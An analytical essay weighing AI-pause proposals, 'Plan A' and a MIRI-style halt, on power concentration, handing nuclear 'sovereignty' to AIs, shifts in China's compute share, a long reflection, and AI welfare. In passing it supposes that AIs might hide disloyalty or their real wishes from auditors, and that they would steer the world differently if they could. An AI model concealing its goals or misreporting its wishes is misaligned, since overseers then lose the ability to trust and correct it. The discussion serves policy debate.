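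Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one condition for ending their halt. Monitoring would let other countries see the project's work, but it wouldn't determine who directed the project or received its benefits. Either the United States or China could veto the project, and other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues expect the council may admit countries with specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands would be a strong candidate because of its chipmaking machines.

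The veto would stop either power from legally building superintelligence for itself, but the two could still build it together and divide the benefits between them. Inspectors from other countries might see this happening and be unable to prevent it.

### Plan A's handover

Plan A ends with AIs holding the most dangerous powers. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander divides government into two layers. Around 2040, once people are very certain that their expert-level AIs are aligned, those AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempting a coup tried to launch the missiles, the AI controlling them would refuse.

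Alexander reasons that misaligned humans might cause nuclear war, cheating or the collapse of the deal, and that aligned AIs could prevent all three. Building superintelligence would still require stronger proof of alignment than the handover does.

The line between the two layers would be hard to draw. A president who sends troops into the capital during a riot may be restoring order or starting a coup. Somebody would have to write rules for such cases, and the AIs would have to interpret them. If leaders could change the rules later, a would-be dictator would do that first, but if nobody could, any mistake in them would be permanent. An AI that prevents coups might also protect a dictator who was already in power when it took over.

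Before the handover, the United States and China could each refuse to go ahead. Alexander describes the other countries as observers without a real vote, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that after the handover humans would have no leverage, so the AIs wouldn't need their cooperation. He would prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario, and reports that Plan A's authors would too.

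Most people would become very rich. In the scenario, the public dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. But Kokotajlo warns that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

Plan A's best protection against a seizure of power comes before the handover. Companies in several countries, each with its own regulator, would have comparable AIs. They would also publish their training methods, which would make an AI's loyalty to a president or chief executive harder to hide than it is now. A plotter would have to gain control of many AIs that rivals were watching, which is harder than capturing one laboratory. However, only AIs could fully audit most of the training data, so people would have to trust some AIs to find disloyalty in others.

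### Does the pause itself concentrate power?

A pause would give governments new powers long before anyone built superintelligence. Officials would know who owned large numbers of chips, and under MIRI's draft they could also ban research and question scientists about their work. Ramez Naam, in a criticism Mowshowitz responds to, compares Plan A's restrictions to those of some of the worst governments in history and thinks they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy.

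Mowshowitz considers this hyperbole, since democracies already ban many drugs and make people report their incomes, and they imposed lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. He notes that most people who equate limits on computing with dictatorship don't expect superintelligence soon. If they are right about the timing, they should oppose the plan. His examples show that a democracy can survive intrusive rules. But governments lifted most of their Covid restrictions within a few years, and a pause might need inspectors for decades.

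Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers in their proposed agreement. They reply that the current race is much more dangerous, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They argue that a halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first, and that narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and public reporting could limit abuse in the meantime. They also note that the American government already surveils people extensively, including Americans, but this probably won't reassure many of the people who raise the objection.

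The comparison with the race is partly convincing, because a list of chip owners is much less useful to a tyrant than a superintelligence. But two governments would control the council, and in practice that might mean two leaders, which is within MIRI's range of one to ten people. During the halt they could only stop others from building superintelligence, and once it ended they would decide who built it. The halt would therefore reduce the concentration of power only if somebody used the time to create the better institutions. Negotiators could make that more likely by requiring the council to admit more members before it approved any training beyond a certain level.

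### Would Plan A strengthen China?

In the Forethought article where he criticized Plan A's build-up of chips, Davidson also worries about who would win if the deal failed. China is behind the United States in computing power and in developing new methods. Plan A would narrow the gap in computing power and close the gap in methods.

Davidson takes his figures for shares of the world's AI computing power from Plan A. The table shows them beside an estimate from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier AI together.

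| | United States | China | Everyone else | US share ÷ China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Just before the deal, in Plan A | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| 2040, in Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |

If the deal collapsed in 2040 and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would begin the race much closer to the United States than it is now. If both countries destroyed them, they would return to the shares in the second row, but China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China's manufacturing advantage could then make it dominant, which he expects would probably lead to a single global dictator.

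China might do even better than these figures suggest. Its share in late 2025 was nearly twice what Plan A assumes it will be just before the deal, so destroying the new data centres might leave China with more than a tenth of American computing power.

But the table shows the biggest gain for all the other countries, whose share nearly quadruples. The United States has a majority of the world's chips today, but in 2040 no country would. This would make it harder for anyone to gain dominance gradually. It would help less if one country could go from expert-level AI to superintelligence in weeks, before the others combined against it.

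Davidson doesn't think his objection is decisive, because Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. He would prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance of power. It would be harder to persuade China to accept that version, and people in other countries might not prefer an American monopoly. Scher and colleagues also consider the loss of the American lead a drawback of their own agreement.

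China's leaders may not share their country's interests either. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but leave Xi Jinping and his circle with less power. The reader thought the scenario treated China as a single actor, while distinguishing carefully between the American president, Congress and the companies. Somebody replied that China's leaders would lose far more if the United States won the race, and might even die. That gives them a reason to sign the deal, but they would have less reason to stay in it once China had nearly caught up.

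### A long reflection

Even if power were divided fairly, people would still have to decide how to use it. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it values before it does anything irreversible. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), the reflection comes after people have made extinction unlikely and before they try to achieve humanity's full potential. MacAskill has written that a complete long reflection seems unlikely, but that people could still treat it as an ideal.

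A pause would provide some of the time, but people would also need stability and the freedom to change their minds. Plan A's 2030s would be very unstable. Kokotajlo expects today's political factions to break up and new ideologies to replace many old ones, with AIs supplying many of the ideas. People would still think at their usual speed. They would debate whether AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves, but in Alexander's account they would probably not agree. Each country would give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would bargain over the differences.

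In the scenario's epilogue, governments then negotiate a treaty to divide up space, with rules against slavery and torture. Everyone on Earth receives a claim to part of space. One reader asked why the negotiators didn't first have their superintelligences work out what an ideal civilization would look like. An author agreed that AIs might be able to solve nearly all such problems and that asking them was basically the right approach, but said the team had wanted to describe a concrete outcome.

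Some readers wanted AIs to work out what people would want if they had thought for much longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. A common objection is that someone who had thought for a thousand years might have values that people today would find alien. One reader replied that the AI should simulate many such futures and act only where the results matched one another and people's present values. This might be quicker than a long reflection, but people would have to trust the AI's account of their future opinions.

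AI could also end reflection early. Another reader feared that religious believers would ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their loyalty. Someone else expected this to affect only a small share of people and thought even strict believers would change over a very long time.

MIRI's halt would be calmer, since AI would stop improving, but it may not last long enough. *Pause at least after unipolarity* proposes a pause that would begin once somebody has a worldwide monopoly on force and could last centuries. The author hopes a peacefully assembled coalition like Plan A's will hold this monopoly, but thinks a victorious country or a misaligned AI could hold it instead. Ideally, countries would keep their sovereignty except over military matters and more powerful AI. Such a pause could last, but people would be reflecting under a power that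 nobody could remove and that might oppose some of their conclusions.

So neither plan would produce a long reflection by itself. Governments could come closer to one by agreeing at the start on decisions that nobody may make during the pause, such as making permanent claims in space or giving AIs values that people can't later change.

### Would the pause wrong the AIs?

Under Plan A, people would hold AIs at expert level for about five years. One critic pointed out that Plan A covers the economics of this pause at length but never discusses in its main text whether the pause is fair to the AIs. Plan A concedes in a footnote that the AIs would steer the world in a different direction if they could.

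Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks it unwise to dismiss the possibility, even if it is unlikely. A low probability could matter a great deal because there would be so many AIs. If a billion of them thought a hundred times as fast as people for five years, they would have:

10⁹ × 100 × 5 = 500 billion years of experience

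If there were a 1% chance that the copies were conscious, the expected total would be five billion years of experience, about an eighth of what all living people experience in five years. This assumes that each copy counts separately and that faster thinking means more experience, and either assumption could be wrong.

The AIs would have grounds to complain that people confined them, watched everything they did, and deliberately made some of them misaligned to study them. They would probably have weaker grounds to complain that people stopped improving them, since nobody wrongs a person by declining to make them cleverer. Plan A does include welfare teams, payment for work, a right to refuse unpleasant tasks, and a promise to store old models instead of deleting them. Storing the models would at least allow people to make amends later.

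One reader noticed that the plan rewards misaligned AIs for cooperating and asked whether aligned ones would get anything. An author said aligned AIs should be rewarded too. The reader still worried that developers would see wanting nothing as a sign of alignment, and that training would hide an AI's wishes instead of removing them. If so, an AI's claim to be content would be poor evidence of its actual wishes.

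The critic did not conclude that the pause was wrong, since releasing an AI before anyone could trust it might be disastrous. A race would probably create similar AIs with fewer protections, and a halt at today's level would avoid creating them for a while. Under Plan A, governments could run fewer copies until researchers understood more about consciousness. But running fewer copies would slow alignment research, and voters would have to approve the reduction while living on a dividend funded by the AIs' work.
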